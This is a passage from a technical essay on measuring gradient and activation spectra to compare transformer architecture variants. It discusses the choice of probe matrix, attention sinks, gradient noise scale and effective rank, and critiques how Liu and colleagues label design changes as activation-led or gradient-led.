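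The missing test takes little compute if the checkpoints still exist. One backward pass yields the gradients of every matrix, so a researcher could compute all four spectra for all 16 variants at matched loss, 64 in total. They could then classify the 15 transitions separately with each probe and count how many keep their label. FixedWin and VTE matter most here because Liu and colleagues classify both as gradient-led.

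The evidence on repeatability is also narrow, because the three-seed control covered only FlexWin and did not compare $W_O$ with other matrices. Repeatability alone is a poor reason to prefer a probe. The difference between variants should be large relative to the spread between seeds. A probe whose effective rank differs by 10 between variants and by 1 between seeds is more useful than one whose effective rank differs by 0.5 between variants and by 0.2 between seeds, even though the second varies less between seeds.

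### MLP output matrices

The case that the MLP output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ keeps a constant role across this chain is at least as strong as the case for $W_O$. All 16 variants inherit the same kind of MLP from the baseline, and none of the 15 steps modifies it. Liu and colleagues justify choosing $W_O$ by comparing it with the query, key and value matrices, which does not rule out $W_{\text{out}}$.

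The gradient of $W_{\text{out}}$ shows how training is changing what the MLP adds to the stream. Attention changes affect it only indirectly, through the contents of the stream and the error signal, so it is less sensitive to the changes most of these variants introduce but useful as a control. In FixedWin, for example, the longer sequences could explain the shift in gradient concentration. Sequence length would be a plausible cause if the $W_{\text{out}}$ and $W_O$ spectra became more concentrated by a similar amount, but the new attention pattern would be the better explanation if only the $W_O$ spectrum changed.

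Both matrices share a distortion, which Lu (2026), in *Mean Mode Screaming*, analysed in diffusion transformers (image generators built from transformer blocks). Let $y_t$ be the input to such a matrix at token $t$ and $\delta_t$ the derivative at its output. Split each into its mean over the $T$ tokens, marked with a bar, and the deviation from that mean, marked with a tilde. The cross terms vanish, which leaves

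$$\nabla_W L = T\,\bar{y}^{\top}\bar{\delta} + \sum_t \tilde{y}_t^{\top}\tilde{\delta}_t$$

The gradient norm grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ in the number of tokens $T$ when tokens differ, because their contributions partly cancel, and as $T$ when all tokens look alike, because the contributions add up. With 256 tokens, the norm can therefore be up to 16 times larger when tokens look alike. Lu trained a 400-layer model that collapsed partway through training. At the moment of collapse, the gradient norms of both $W_O$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ in the worst layers reached about 13 times the value for independent tokens.

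Query and key gradients instead fell by about four orders of magnitude after the spike. Once all value vectors are equal, shifting attention between them doesn't change the output, so the gradients with respect to the attention scores are zero. Lu's models were extremely deep and generated images, so language models of ordinary depth may never come close to this collapse. But the split holds exactly for any weight matrix applied token by token, so a researcher can compute both parts and check whether a difference in norms comes from tokens being more similar.

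A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, each with its own $W_{\text{out}}$. An expert's gradient covers only the tokens that expert received, so no single matrix in a mixture variant directly matches $W_{\text{out}}$ in a dense variant.

### Normalization layers and the gradient noise scale

Normalization layers are much smaller probes. The learned scale of one LayerNorm has 768 weights at the baseline's width, compared with 589,824 in $W_O$, so recording a separate gradient for every example takes little memory.

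Gray, Tiwari and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale*, used these gradients to estimate the *gradient noise scale*, a measure that McCandlish and colleagues introduced in 2018. Suppose the gradients of single examples have mean $G$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The simplified noise scale, which is the version people usually measure, is

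$$B_{\text{simple}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{\lVert G \rVert^2}$$

The trace $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of the gradient's entries. Averaging over $B$ examples divides it by $B$, so the noise scale is the batch size at which the noise and the true gradient have equal squared length. Increasing the batch size makes each update much more accurate when the batch is well below the noise scale, but helps little when it is well above.

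Researchers estimate the noise scale from gradient norms at two batch sizes. For example, the mean squared norm might be 642 for single examples and 12 for batches of 64. Then

$$\lVert G \rVert^2 = \frac{64 \times 12 - 642}{64 - 1} = 2, \qquad \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) = \frac{642 - 12}{1 - 1/64} = 640$$

and the noise scale is 320 examples.

Gray and colleagues trained a language model with 111 million parameters and computed the noise scale for each type of layer. During training, the noise scales of the LayerNorm and attention layers both closely tracked that of the whole model, which was about 1.4 times as large. The advantage of LayerNorm is mainly that their custom GPU code could record its per-example gradient norms without slowing training. They then increased the batch size linearly during training to follow the noise scale, which cut training time by 18% compared with a fixed batch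 size, with three seeds for each schedule. The experiment did not include a growing batch chosen without the LayerNorm measurement, so it is unclear whether the measurement is needed to find such a schedule.

The factor of 1.4 is the weak point when comparing architectures. Gray and colleagues established it by following one design through training, and it might differ between designs. If the factor were 1.4 in one variant and 1.0 in another, two models with equal LayerNorm readings would differ by 40% in whole-model noise scale.

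Two later studies do not test the LayerNorm shortcut because they estimated the noise scale from whole-model gradients. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured the noise scale of language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, averaging over 4,096 batches to reduce the error. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released measurements from 433 training runs of language, image-classification and diffusion models. Its results show that tuning matters, since raising the learning rate by factors of 8 and 16 in one language-model setup changed the noise scale nearly tenfold. Well-tuned runs with different batch sizes followed similar paths, and models of different widths had roughly the same noise scale at equal loss. This is encouraging for comparisons at matched loss, although width was the only part of the architecture that varied within each task.

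The usual derivation of the gradient noise scale assumes that the optimizer steps along the gradient, which Muon does not do. *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales* (2026) develops separate noise scales for optimizers that use only the signs of gradient entries and for spectral optimizers, the family that includes Muon. The ordinary noise scale may therefore not mean the same thing before and after the chain switches to Muon.

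The chain seems to have no normalization weights to probe. The RoPE variant has 123.57 million parameters, and its token table and block matrices add up to that total when rounded to the same precision. Learned scales for the inputs of its 24 layers would raise the total to 123.59 million.

Other designs have such weights but change what they do. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests several. PreAffine multiplies the residual stream by a learned vector before RMSNorm, GatedNorm adds a learned gate after it, and Dynamic Tanh replaces normalization with a function that acts on each entry separately. The paper also reports that a few dimensions of the stream carry very large activations for nearly all tokens. In one model, the learned RMSNorm scale for such a dimension fell to 0.004, while most scales stayed close to 1. The gradient of a scale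 weight is the sum, over tokens, of the normalized activation times the error signal, so these few dimensions can dominate it. Adding GatedNorm to a 2-billion-parameter model cut its largest activation from 2,800 to 430. A normalization probe could therefore mostly measure the loss of these outliers.

### Keys, values and the first token

Many attention heads direct much of their attention to the first token, whatever the text. Researchers call this an *attention sink*. A common explanation is that attention weights have to sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to add places them on a token whose value vector is small.

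In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) found that gradients also concentrate at the first token during backpropagation. They measured each token's activation gradient at the normalized input of every attention layer, in models they trained and in four public models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The first token's gradient norm was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens. In a model with 1 billion parameters, they also separated the gradients of queries, keys and values. The spike at the first token was largest in the value gradients and smaller in the key gradients, while the query gradients stayed comparatively flat. The first token's own query gradient is exactly zero because that token can attend only to itself.

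The spike at the values occurs because a value vector's gradient is an attention-weighted sum of error signals. Suppose 1,024 positions each give half their attention to the first token. Its value vector then receives about 512 units of attention, against about 0.5 for an average other token. The weighted sum of the error signals is about 512 times as long as a single signal if they all point the same way, and about 16 times as long if they are independent. A query's gradient depends only on its own position's attention, so it cannot accumulate across positions in this way.

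This can distort the gradient of $W_V$, which adds up one contribution per token. Normalization gives all tokens' input vectors roughly equal length, so it does not shrink the first token's contribution. If 1,023 ordinary tokens make contributions of length 1 in random directions, their sum has a length of about 32, and a single first-token contribution of length 50 would outweigh it. The gradient's spectrum could also look too concentrated. Qiu and colleagues describe how extremely large activations make the sink token's normalized vector nearly the same every time. If so, the gradients of different texts share a large common factor, even if the texts have little in common.

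Architecture changes can strengthen or weaken the sink. Under a local window, most later tokens cannot attend to the first token. Qiu and colleagues report weaker sinks in a model with gated attention and none on real tokens in a model with learned sink parameters. A difference in the $W_V$ gradient between such variants may mostly reflect the loss of the sink. Computing the gradient with and without the first token's contribution would show how much of the difference comes from the sink.

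The concentration also affects what a model learns. When Chen and colleagues trained models with a modification that weakened sink-related gradients on the value path, the attention sinks remained, but the very large activations at the first token mostly disappeared. The researchers suggest that these activations develop because they shrink the gradient that passes back through RMSNorm. The place of measurement therefore matters too, since the spike is large at the normalized input, but the gradient norm in the residual stream changes little from layer to layer.

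$W_O$ avoids this problem because each position contributes only its own gathered vector and error signal. But a head that attends mostly to the sink gathers a vector close to zero, so it adds little to the gradient of $W_O$, even if the loss would fall quickly once the head attended elsewhere.

### When $W_O$ changes or disappears

$W_O$ kept its role in a chain of GPT-2-sized models, but newer designs do not always preserve that role. *Gated attention* commonly multiplies the gathered vector $z_i$ by a learned gate $g_i$, with entries between 0 and 1, before applying $W_O$. The gradient for $W_O$ becomes $\sum_i (g_i \odot z_i)^{\top}\delta_i$, where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, so positions with gate entries near 0 contribute almost nothing. $W_O$ still writes to the stream, but the gate also affects how much it writes, so a fair comparison should record the gate's gradient as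 well.

DeepSeek (2026) replaced the single attention output matrix, $W_O$, with two stages in its V4 models. The first stage maps each group of heads to a shorter vector, and the second maps the combined short vectors to the residual stream. Only the second stage's matrix writes to the stream, and its input is already compressed. *Rethinking Attention Output Projection* (2026) replaces $W_O$ with a Hadamard transform, a fixed mixing pattern of plus and minus signs. This removes about a quarter of the attention parameters and leaves no dense output matrix to probe.

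One way to keep the comparison going is to compute the product that $W_O$'s gradient would have contained:

$$M = \sum_i z_i^{\top} \delta_i$$

$M$ can be computed whether or not the model stores a full $W_O$, because it requires only the heads' gathered vectors and the derivative at the attention layer's output. In an ordinary transformer, $M$ is the gradient of $W_O$. In a two-stage design with matrices $A$ and $B$, where the output is $z_i A B$, the gradient of $B$ is $A^{\top}M$, and the gradient of $A$ is $MB^{\top}$, limited to the entries that the grouping allows. If the transform is fixed, $M$ describes a change that training cannot make directly. $M$ is a fair measure of sensitivity in all these designs, but it shows what training is updating only where the model has weights to update.

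A variant may also lack separate query, key or value matrices. In DeepSeek's V4 models, the same vector serves as both key and value, so its gradient combines its effect on where a head attends with its effect on what information the head passes on. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) argues that transformers may not need separate query weights.

V4 also has several parallel residual streams, a design known as hyper-connections. $W_O$ still produces one vector per token, but learned weights then distribute that vector over the streams. The vector's gradient is the sum of the streams' gradients, weighted by those same weights, so it can change when only the weights change.

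Qiu and colleagues trained hybrid models that combine ordinary attention with linear attention, which omits the softmax, at a ratio of one to three. With hybrids, the last blocks of two variants may use different mechanisms, so it would be better to compare the last ordinary-attention block in each. For a model with no attention, the nearest equivalent of $W_O$ is the output projection of whichever layer mixes information between tokens. $W_{\text{out}}$ is the safer common probe if both models have ordinary MLPs.

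### Which layer to measure

Liu and colleagues support their use of the last layer with an ablation over depth. In three 36-layer variants, they measured the tail of the activation spectrum at several depths after about 0.2 billion training tokens, then checked how well each layer's measurement ranked the batch sizes by the number of tokens each run would need. The last layer gave the strongest positive correlation in all three variants, while early and middle layers gave correlations that were weak or inconsistent in sign. The 36-layer sweep had only four batch sizes, so even a perfect ranking would not be rare by chance. The result supports forecasting from last-layer activations, but it gives no reason to prefer the last layer for gradient spectra, which the ablation did not measure.

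No attention layer follows the last block, so its output at position $i$ can affect only the prediction made at position $i$. The outputs of earlier blocks can also affect later predictions. If an early block stores a name that is needed for a prediction 50 tokens later, the gradient from that prediction's error reaches the early block's $W_O$ through attention, but not the last block's $W_O$ at the position where the name appeared. A probe in the last block can therefore miss part of what a new attention pattern changes. However, the last block has the same relation to the output in models of any depth, whereas block 6 is halfway through a 12-layer model and a sixth of the way through a 36-layer one.

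Researchers who estimate *data influence*, the effect of training examples on a model's predictions, have faced the same choice. A simple influence score is the inner product of two examples' gradients in a chosen layer. The matrix $\mathcal{G}\mathcal{G}^{\top}$, where $\mathcal{G}$ is Liu and colleagues' table of per-sample gradients, contains exactly these inner products, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values of $\mathcal{G}$. Findings about how similar examples' gradients are in different layers therefore also apply to gradient spectra.

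These studies disagree on the best layer. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) argued against using the final layer of text classifiers, because the gradients of different examples are too similar there, and recommended the first layer. *Farewell to Aimless Large-scale Pretraining* (2023) found that, for selecting pretraining data, gradients worked better the closer the layer was to the output. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, added noise to the training data of eight language-understanding tasks, used influence scores to remove 30% of the examples, and retrained the models. Across four models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, middle attention layers worked better than the first layer. They also found that how much gradients cancel, the basis of the 2022 argument, did not reliably predict which layers work well.

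All three studies judged layers by how well they identify useful or harmful data, and the best layer for comparing architectures may be a different one. Their disagreement is still a good reason not to rely on a single depth. A modest check is to measure $W_O$ in an early, a middle and the last block and see whether the variants differ in the same direction at each. The choice of blocks still matters, because a single LSWA block shows only one of the two window lengths, and one SparseV block has no $W_O$ if SparseV inherits the missing attention layer from its competition record.

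### Matching the probe to the comparison

The suitable probe depends on which parts of the architecture the variants share.

| Probe | Constant role | Known distortion | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_O$, last block | Yes in the 16-variant chain; not with gates, two-stage or fixed output projections | Responds to changes before and after it; grows when tokens look alike; misses effects on later positions | Changes to attention windows or value pathways |
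| $W_O$, several depths | As above, if the chosen blocks all have attention of the same type | Block numbers do not match between models of different depth | Changes that may act early in the stack |
| $W_{\text{out}}$ | Yes in the chain; not between dense and mixture-of-experts models | Grows when tokens look alike; responds to attention only indirectly | A control for $W_O$; models with and without attention |
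| $W_Q$, $W_K$ | No, if windows, position encoding or score scaling change | Vanish when attention locks onto one token or all values are equal; key gradients spike at the first token | Variants with identical attention rules |
| $W_V$ | No, if values come partly from other layers or tables | The first token can dominate | Variants with the same value pathway and similar attention sinks |
| Normalization scales | Only if both variants have them in the same places | A few dimensions with very large activations can dominate; the link to the whole model may differ between designs | Tracking the noise scale within one design |
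| $M$, the product of gathered vectors and error signals | Yes, wherever heads gather vectors and write to a stream | May describe changes that training cannot make | Variants with different or missing output projections |

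## Measuring how concentrated the gradients are

Two models can have equal gradient norms for $W_O$ even though the gradients from different held-out texts are much more similar in direction in one model than in the other. The gradient spectrum measures this similarity.

### From held-out sequences to singular values

Liu and colleagues start with 512 validation sequences. For each sequence $m$ they take the mean next-token loss $L_m$ and compute its gradient for one matrix, by default the $W_O$ of the last block, whose role stays constant along their chain. Flattening this gradient gives a row $g_m$, and stacking the $M = 512$ rows gives the matrix

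$$G = \begin{bmatrix} g_1 \\ \vdots \\ g_M \end{bmatrix}$$

Ordinary training code sums the gradients of all sequences in a batch, so a researcher has to compute each sequence's gradient separately. The simplest way is to run one sequence at a time. A faster way is to save the inputs $Z_m$ and the error signals $\Delta_m$ at $W_O$ for each sequence, with one row per token. After the backward pass, $g_m$ can be computed as the flattened product $Z_m^{\top}\Delta_m$.

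For a 768 × 768 weight matrix, $G$ has about 302 million entries and takes up 1.2 gigabytes. An MLP output matrix takes four times as much. Decomposing such a wide table directly is slow, but the 512 × 512 matrix of inner products, $K = GG^{\top}$, yields the same singular values. Write $G = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $\Sigma$ holds the singular values on its diagonal and the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular and have length 1. Then $V^{\top}V = I$, so

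$$K = U\Sigma V^{\top} V \Sigma U^{\top} = U\Sigma^2 U^{\top}$$

The eigenvalues of $K$ are therefore the squared singular values of $G$. $K$ takes up one megabyte, while the opposite product, $G^{\top}G$, would take up 1.4 terabytes. Computing $K$ takes about 77 billion multiplications, which a GPU finishes quickly. The whole of $G$ never has to be in memory, because the program can split the columns of $G$ into blocks, compute the inner products for each block and add them up.

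The shortcut loses some precision. With 32-bit numbers, rounding errors swamp eigenvalues smaller than about a ten-millionth of the largest, and therefore singular values smaller than about 1/3,000 of the largest. Accumulating $K$ in 64-bit numbers avoids this.

### A spectrum worked by hand

Suppose three sequences produce these gradients for a matrix with three weights:

$$G = \begin{bmatrix} 24 & -3 & 0 \\ 18 & 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 15 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad K = GG^{\top} = \begin{bmatrix} 585 & 420 & 0 \\ 420 & 340 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 225 \end{bmatrix}$$

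One eigenvalue of $K$ is 225. The other two add up to 585 + 340 = 925 and multiply to 585 × 340 − 420² = 22,500, so they are 900 and 25. Taking square roots gives singular values of 30, 15 and 5.

The first two gradients are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.94. They share one strong direction, with singular value 30, and differ along a weak one, with singular value 5. The third gradient is perpendicular to both, so its length, 15, is the remaining singular value.

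Dividing the singular values by their sum gives proportions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their entropy is 0.898, and the effective rank is $e^{0.898} \approx 2.45$. Applying the same formula to the squared values gives 1.81. A related measure, the *participation ratio*, divides the squared sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their squares:

$$\frac{(900 + 225 + 25)^2}{900^2 + 225^2 + 25^2} \approx 1.54$$

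*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) explains that the participation ratio is less sensitive than effective rank to a long tail of small values. So the same three gradients can count as 1.5, 1.8 or 2.5 directions. Liu and colleagues do not state whether their gradient results use singular values or their squares.

The *power-law slope* $\alpha$ of the singular values is the negative of the slope of a straight line fitted to $\log \sigma_k$ against $\log k$. It depends on which ranks the fit includes. In the example, $\alpha$ is 1 over ranks 1 to 2, 2.71 over ranks 2 to 3, and 1.56 over all three. Squaring the singular values doubles $\alpha$.

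The optimizer study *Spectra* reports that about 1.5% of directions form a dominant spike in the gradient spectra of language models, followed by a long tail. A single straight line fitted to both the spike and the tail describes neither well. For activations, Liu and colleagues fit only the tail, using ranks 100–200 in 12-layer models, 200–400 in 36-layer models and 400–800 in 48-layer models. A gradient spectrum from 512 sequences ends at rank 512, so the 400–800 range cannot be used for it.

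### What else changes a gradient spectrum

Several recent papers apply effective rank to gradients without comparing the gradients of different sequences. *MI-Distillation* (2026) and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) apply it to the gradient matrix in its original shape, such as 768 × 768, which measures how many input and output directions the gradient involves. By contrast, the effective rank of $G$ would be 1 if all 512 sequences had identical gradients, even if the shared gradient had hundreds of strong directions as a matrix. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) applies the formula to the derivative of a network's final stream vector with respect to its first, which doesn't involve the loss or compare texts.

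Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, fine-tuned three speech-recognition models on five Chinese dialects at three learning rates. At each of 391 updates, they stacked one gradient per dialect as the rows of a matrix, covering most or all of the weights being trained. They then computed the participation ratio, which depends on the lengths of the rows as well as their directions and here runs from 1 to 5. In runs that converged, the ratio rose quickly and stayed near 5. In failed runs, it stayed low for long periods or kept fluctuating. They found the ratio a clearer sign of stability than the cosines between the gradients.

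$K$ depends only on the gradients' lengths and the cosines between them. For five equally long gradients with the same cosine $c$ between every pair, the participation ratio is $5/(1 + 4c^2)$, which is 4.8 at $c = 0.1$ and 3.7 at $c = 0.3$, so it adds no information beyond the cosines. It does add information when the lengths differ. If all five gradients are perpendicular but one is ten times as long as the others, the ratio falls to 1.08. A concentrated spectrum may therefore mean that the gradients point in similar directions, or that one of them is very large. Dividing each gradient by its length and recomputing the spectrum distinguishes the two cases. The same check would be useful for $G$, where a few unusual web pages could dominate.

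Another choice is whether to subtract the mean gradient. Liu and colleagues center the activations before computing their covariance, but they define the gradient spectrum on $G$ itself, which includes the mean gradient $\bar g$, so the largest squared singular value is at least $M\lVert \bar g \rVert^2$. An uncentered spectrum therefore reflects both the size of the mean gradient and the variation of individual gradients around it. A researcher can compute both versions from $K$. Centering $K$ means subtracting from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adding the overall mean.

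Besides capping the rank, the number of samples biases the effective rank. *The Geometry of Saturation* (2026), a study of classification from few examples, derives a bias that shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size and depends on the shape of the whole spectrum. Two variants with different spectra can therefore have different biases even if both use 512 sequences. Recomputing the comparison with 256 sequences is a check that takes little compute, because it needs only a corner of $K$.

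### The activation spectrum

The companion measurement is the covariance spectrum of the final layer's activations, which Liu and colleagues compute from 33.6 million token positions. If a few eigenvalues dominate, most of the variation between tokens lies along a few directions.

The final slopes of the activation and gradient spectra vary partly independently from one variant to the next in the chain. They can do so because activations reflect what a model has already learned, while gradients reflect what would still change the loss.

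*Spectral Lens* makes its early forecast of token efficiency from activations, not gradients. Batch sizes with steeper activation tails needed more tokens, with a mean rank correlation of 0.97 within 12-layer variants. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of six batch sizes lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94, so a mean of 0.97 corresponds to roughly one such swap for every two variants. Liu and colleagues report no comparable forecast from gradient spectra.

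The forecast also depends on when the researcher measures, and it was usually best at about 20% of training. In VTE, BetterWin and SoftCap, the correlation was strongly negative at first, so a very early measurement would have ranked the batch sizes almost backwards. In FP8Head, LSWA and AttnScale, it later fell to about 0.5. Liu and colleagues do not report how well the validation loss at the same checkpoint would have ranked the batch sizes. Every team already records that loss, and it is unclear how much the spectrum improves on it.

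A higher effective rank is not better in itself. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tracked activation spectra in two public model families and found three phases of pretraining, during which measures of spread both rose and fell. Two checkpoints can therefore have the same effective rank at different stages of development. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) examined the effective rank of the matrix that produces the output scores and concluded that a high value was a by-product of good training settings, not a cause of good performance. For example, strong weight decay could raise the rank while making the model worse.

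The layer has to stay fixed as well. *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations* (Liu, Paquette and Sous) found that the slopes of both activation and gradient spectra change systematically with depth.

### Four labels for design changes

Liu and colleagues use both spectra to classify the steps in their chain. They first measure how much each step improves learning and speed. Let $T$ be the number of tokens a variant needs to reach the target loss and $Q$ the number of tokens it processes per second. For a step from variant $a$ to variant $b$,

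$$\text{TokGain} = \frac{T(a)}{T(b)} - 1, \qquad \text{ThrGain} = \frac{Q(b)}{Q(a)} - 1$$

Suppose $a$ needs 2.0 billion tokens and processes 100,000 per second, while $b$ needs 1.6 billion and processes 90,000 per second. The token gain is 25% and the throughput gain is −10%. Training time falls from 20,000 seconds to about 17,800, a speedup of 1.25 × 0.9 = 1.125.

They then assign one of four labels:

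| Label | Basis | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-led | Token gain with a clear shift in the final activation spectrum, especially the slope among its largest eigenvalues | RoPE, Untied, FlexWin, SoftCap |
| Gradient-led | The main shift is in the gradient spectrum or in the path taken during training; the final activations may change little | FixedWin, VTE |
| Throughput-leaning | Mostly a gain in speed, with smaller changes in activations | SparseV, TruncRoPE, FP8Head, LSWA, AttnScale |
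| Mixed | A gain on one measure and a comparable loss on the other | For instance, fewer tokens but slower processing |

The "throughput-leaning" and "mixed" labels depend mostly on token counts and timings. The spectra are essential only for separating activation-led learning gains from gradient-led ones.

### Two transitions followed through

**From Muon to Untied.** In Muon, the same matrix turns tokens into vectors and final vectors into output scores. Untied gives the output its own matrix, which adds 50,304 × 768, or 38.6 million, weights. The final activation spectrum shifts clearly, so Liu and colleagues call the step activation-led. Their explanation is plausible because the final layer can arrange its vectors differently once the input and output no longer share a matrix.

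The step also raises the starting learning rate for the token vectors from 0.0036 to 0.3 at the reference batch size, a factor of 83. The learning-rate sweep covers only half to double each starting value, so the two ranges do not overlap. Token vectors enter the residual stream directly, and training them at a very different rate could also change the final activations. Training the Muon variant at the higher rate, or Untied at the lower one, would show how much of the shift comes from separating the matrices.

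The step from U-Net to FixedWin makes the attention window local. This changes the concentration of the gradients more sharply than that of the final activations, so the step is gradient-led. Liu and colleagues reason that the new window changes which tokens interact, and therefore how the model updates, but leaves its final features much the same.

The same step also makes the sequences 64 times as long. For activations, Liu and colleagues compensate by using 32,768 short sequences before the step and 512 long ones after it, so both samples contain 33.6 million tokens. For gradients, they use 512 sequences in both cases, so the sample after the step contains 64 times as many tokens.

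Liu and colleagues do not test how far this alone could shift the spectrum, but it can be inferred from how averages behave. Suppose each row is a shared gradient plus noise, and for a short sequence the noise has 320 times the squared length of the shared part. If the noise is independent between tokens, averaging over 64 times as many tokens divides its squared length by 64, so the ratio drops to 5. Suppose also that the noise in different rows is perpendicular. If the shared part has squared length 1 and the noise has squared length $s$, the largest eigenvalue of $K$ is $s + 512$, and the other 511 are all $s$.

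| Summary of the same model's gradients | 1,024-token rows ($s = 320$) | 65,536-token rows ($s = 5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest direction's share of the squared singular values | 0.5% | 17% |
| Effective rank from singular values | 512 | 498 |
| Effective rank from squared values | 511 | 281 |
| Participation ratio | 509 | 34 |

Real gradient noise is stronger in some directions than in others, so real effective ranks would be much lower. Tokens within a document are also not independent, although a sequence of 65,536 tokens usually spans many documents. In the example, longer rows barely change the effective rank computed from singular values but cut the participation ratio by a factor of 15, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the summary used.

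More tokens do not always make a spectrum more concentrated. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) studied the gradient of the loss with respect to a model's output scores. Reconstructing it almost exactly took more components as the batch grew, up to 30,000 for 500,000 tokens. This gradient has a separate row for every token, whereas $G$ averages extra tokens into its existing rows.

A fair check needs no new training if the checkpoints still exist. U-Net's gradients on the 32,768 short sequences already chosen for the activations can be averaged in groups of 64, giving 512 rows that each cover as many tokens as a FixedWin row. The spectrum is then computed from these averaged rows. If averaging moves U-Net's spectrum most of the way towards FixedWin's, the attention pattern explains little of the original shift.

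VTE, the other named gradient-led step, uses long sequences before and after the change, so it avoids this problem and is the better evidence for the category.

### Do the labels hold up?

Liu and colleagues give no numerical thresholds for the labels. They state the exact rank ranges for the activation tail, but the text does not give the range for the head slope used to decide whether a step is activation-led. They also do not define how large a shift must be to count as "clear". The activation and gradient spectra have different natural scales, so a change of 0.1 in one slope is not comparable to a change of 0.1 in the other.

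Dividing each shift by its standard deviation across random seeds would put the shifts on a common scale. A rule could then call a step gradient-led if its gradient slope moved by more than three standard deviations and its activation slope by less than one, and leave unclear cases unlabelled. The cutoffs would be arbitrary, but another team could apply them and get the same answer. Nobody can yet apply such a rule along the chain, because only one variant has seed runs.

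The proposed link between labels and mechanisms is also weak. Liu and colleagues say that changes to how far attention reaches tend to be gradient-led. FixedWin is, but FlexWin, which widens the attention window during training, is activation-led, and LSWA, which mixes long and short windows, is throughput-leaning. A more refined version of the link might still hold, but the kind of design change does not predict the label.

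Liu and colleagues think their forecasting results support the classification. They argue that the early activation signal should last in variants that reshape the learned features and fade in those that mainly improve speed. It fades in three of the five variants they class as speed-oriented (FP8Head, LSWA and AttnScale) but, contrary to their argument, remains strong in the other two (SparseV and TruncRoPE).

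The labels are best read as descriptions of what changed alongside a gain, because a shift in the gradient spectrum may not be what caused the model to learn from fewer tokens.

### The modular-arithmetic toy model

To explain why the spectra behave as they do, Liu and colleagues study a task with a known structure. A sequence moves around a cycle in equal steps, and the model predicts the next number. For example, on a cycle of 12 with steps of 5, the sequence 3, 8, 1, 6 continues with 11. Any function on the cycle is a sum of waves, called *Fourier modes*, that each repeat a whole number of times around it. Liu and colleagues can therefore measure how well a model has learned each mode.

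In the simplest version, each mode $r$ has a target strength $\beta_r$ and a learning rate $\kappa_r$ of its own. If training starts from zero, its learned strength at time $t$ is

$$a_r(t) = \beta_r\big(1 - e^{-\kappa_r t}\big)$$

The activation spectrum consists of the values $a_r^2$, which show what the model has learned. The update spectrum consists of the values $\kappa_r^2(\beta_r - a_r)^2$, which show what it still has to learn, weighted by how fast it learns each component.

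For example, two modes with targets of 1 and learning rates of 2 and 1 start with update strengths of 2 and 1, which give an effective rank of 1.89. At $t = 0.69$ both strengths are 0.5 and the effective rank is 2. At $t = 1.39$ the strengths are 0.125 and 0.25, so the effective rank is 1.89 again, but now the slower mode has the stronger update. The faster mode has the larger activation throughout. A gradient spectrum can therefore look the same at two points in training while the updates concentrate on different features. Distinguishing the two points requires the singular vectors, which give the directions of the updates.

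Liu and colleagues prove that two runs of this model can have the same loss but different activation spectra. If one run learns all modes at the same rate and the other learns them at different rates, their spectra differ at every intermediate loss.

They also prove a version of the forecast. If $\beta_r^2$ falls as $r^{-p}$ and the learning rates fall as $r^{-q}$, the part of the activation spectrum that the model has barely learned falls with slope $\alpha = p + 2q$. If two runs have made equal progress on an early mode $h$, the time they need to learn all modes up to a later mode $R$ is proportional to $(R/h)^q$. For a fixed $p$, a run with a flatter tail has a smaller $q$ and therefore needs less time. With $p = 1$ and $R/h = 16$, a run with tail slope 2 has $q = 0.5$ and needs 4 units of time, while a run with tail slope 3 has $q = 1$ and needs 16.

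These proofs rest on assumptions that the language-model experiments do not meet. Batch size affects the model only through an assumed change in the rates $\kappa_r$, and the model has no sampling noise, so the proof does not explain why small batches should have steeper tails. The theorem compares runs that have learned an early mode equally well, whereas the experiments compare runs after equal numbers of tokens. The theorem's "gradient" is a vector of remaining errors rather than a row of weight gradients, so its results apply to $G$ only by analogy. Liu and colleagues limit these statements to the toy model.

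Other theorems cover three steps of the chain. They show that rotary position encoding makes attention scores depend on relative positions, that an idealized form of Muon takes the steepest step allowed by a cap on the step's largest singular value, and that a separate output matrix allows input-to-output maps that a shared one cannot represent. None of them predicts which spectrum will shift in a language model.

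A two-layer transformer trained on the task illustrates the ideas but does not prove them. Moving from Muon to Untied increased the concentration of its activations on a few Fourier modes about five times as much as either earlier step did. Liu and colleagues use this result to separate Untied, which changes what the model can represent, from RoPE and Muon, which they group as improvements to optimization. In the language-model chain, though, they label both RoPE and Untied activation-led. They did not add FixedWin or VTE to the two-layer transformer, so it does not directly test the gradient-led category.

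## Measuring how gradients change with depth

A gradient spectrum describes one component at a time, but changes to normalization or residual connections affect every layer because they alter the path the error signal takes from the output back to the input. To compare such designs, researchers usually plot a *depth profile*, which shows a gradient norm for each layer or block in order from input to output.

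### What the profile measures

Some published gradient profiles plot the activation gradient of the residual stream at each depth, $g_\ell = \partial L / \partial x_\ell$, while others plot the weight gradient of each block. The weight gradient sums contributions from all tokens, so it can vanish where the activation gradient does not. For example, if two tokens have the same input and opposite error signals, their contributions to the weight gradient cancel, even though each token has a sizeable activation gradient.

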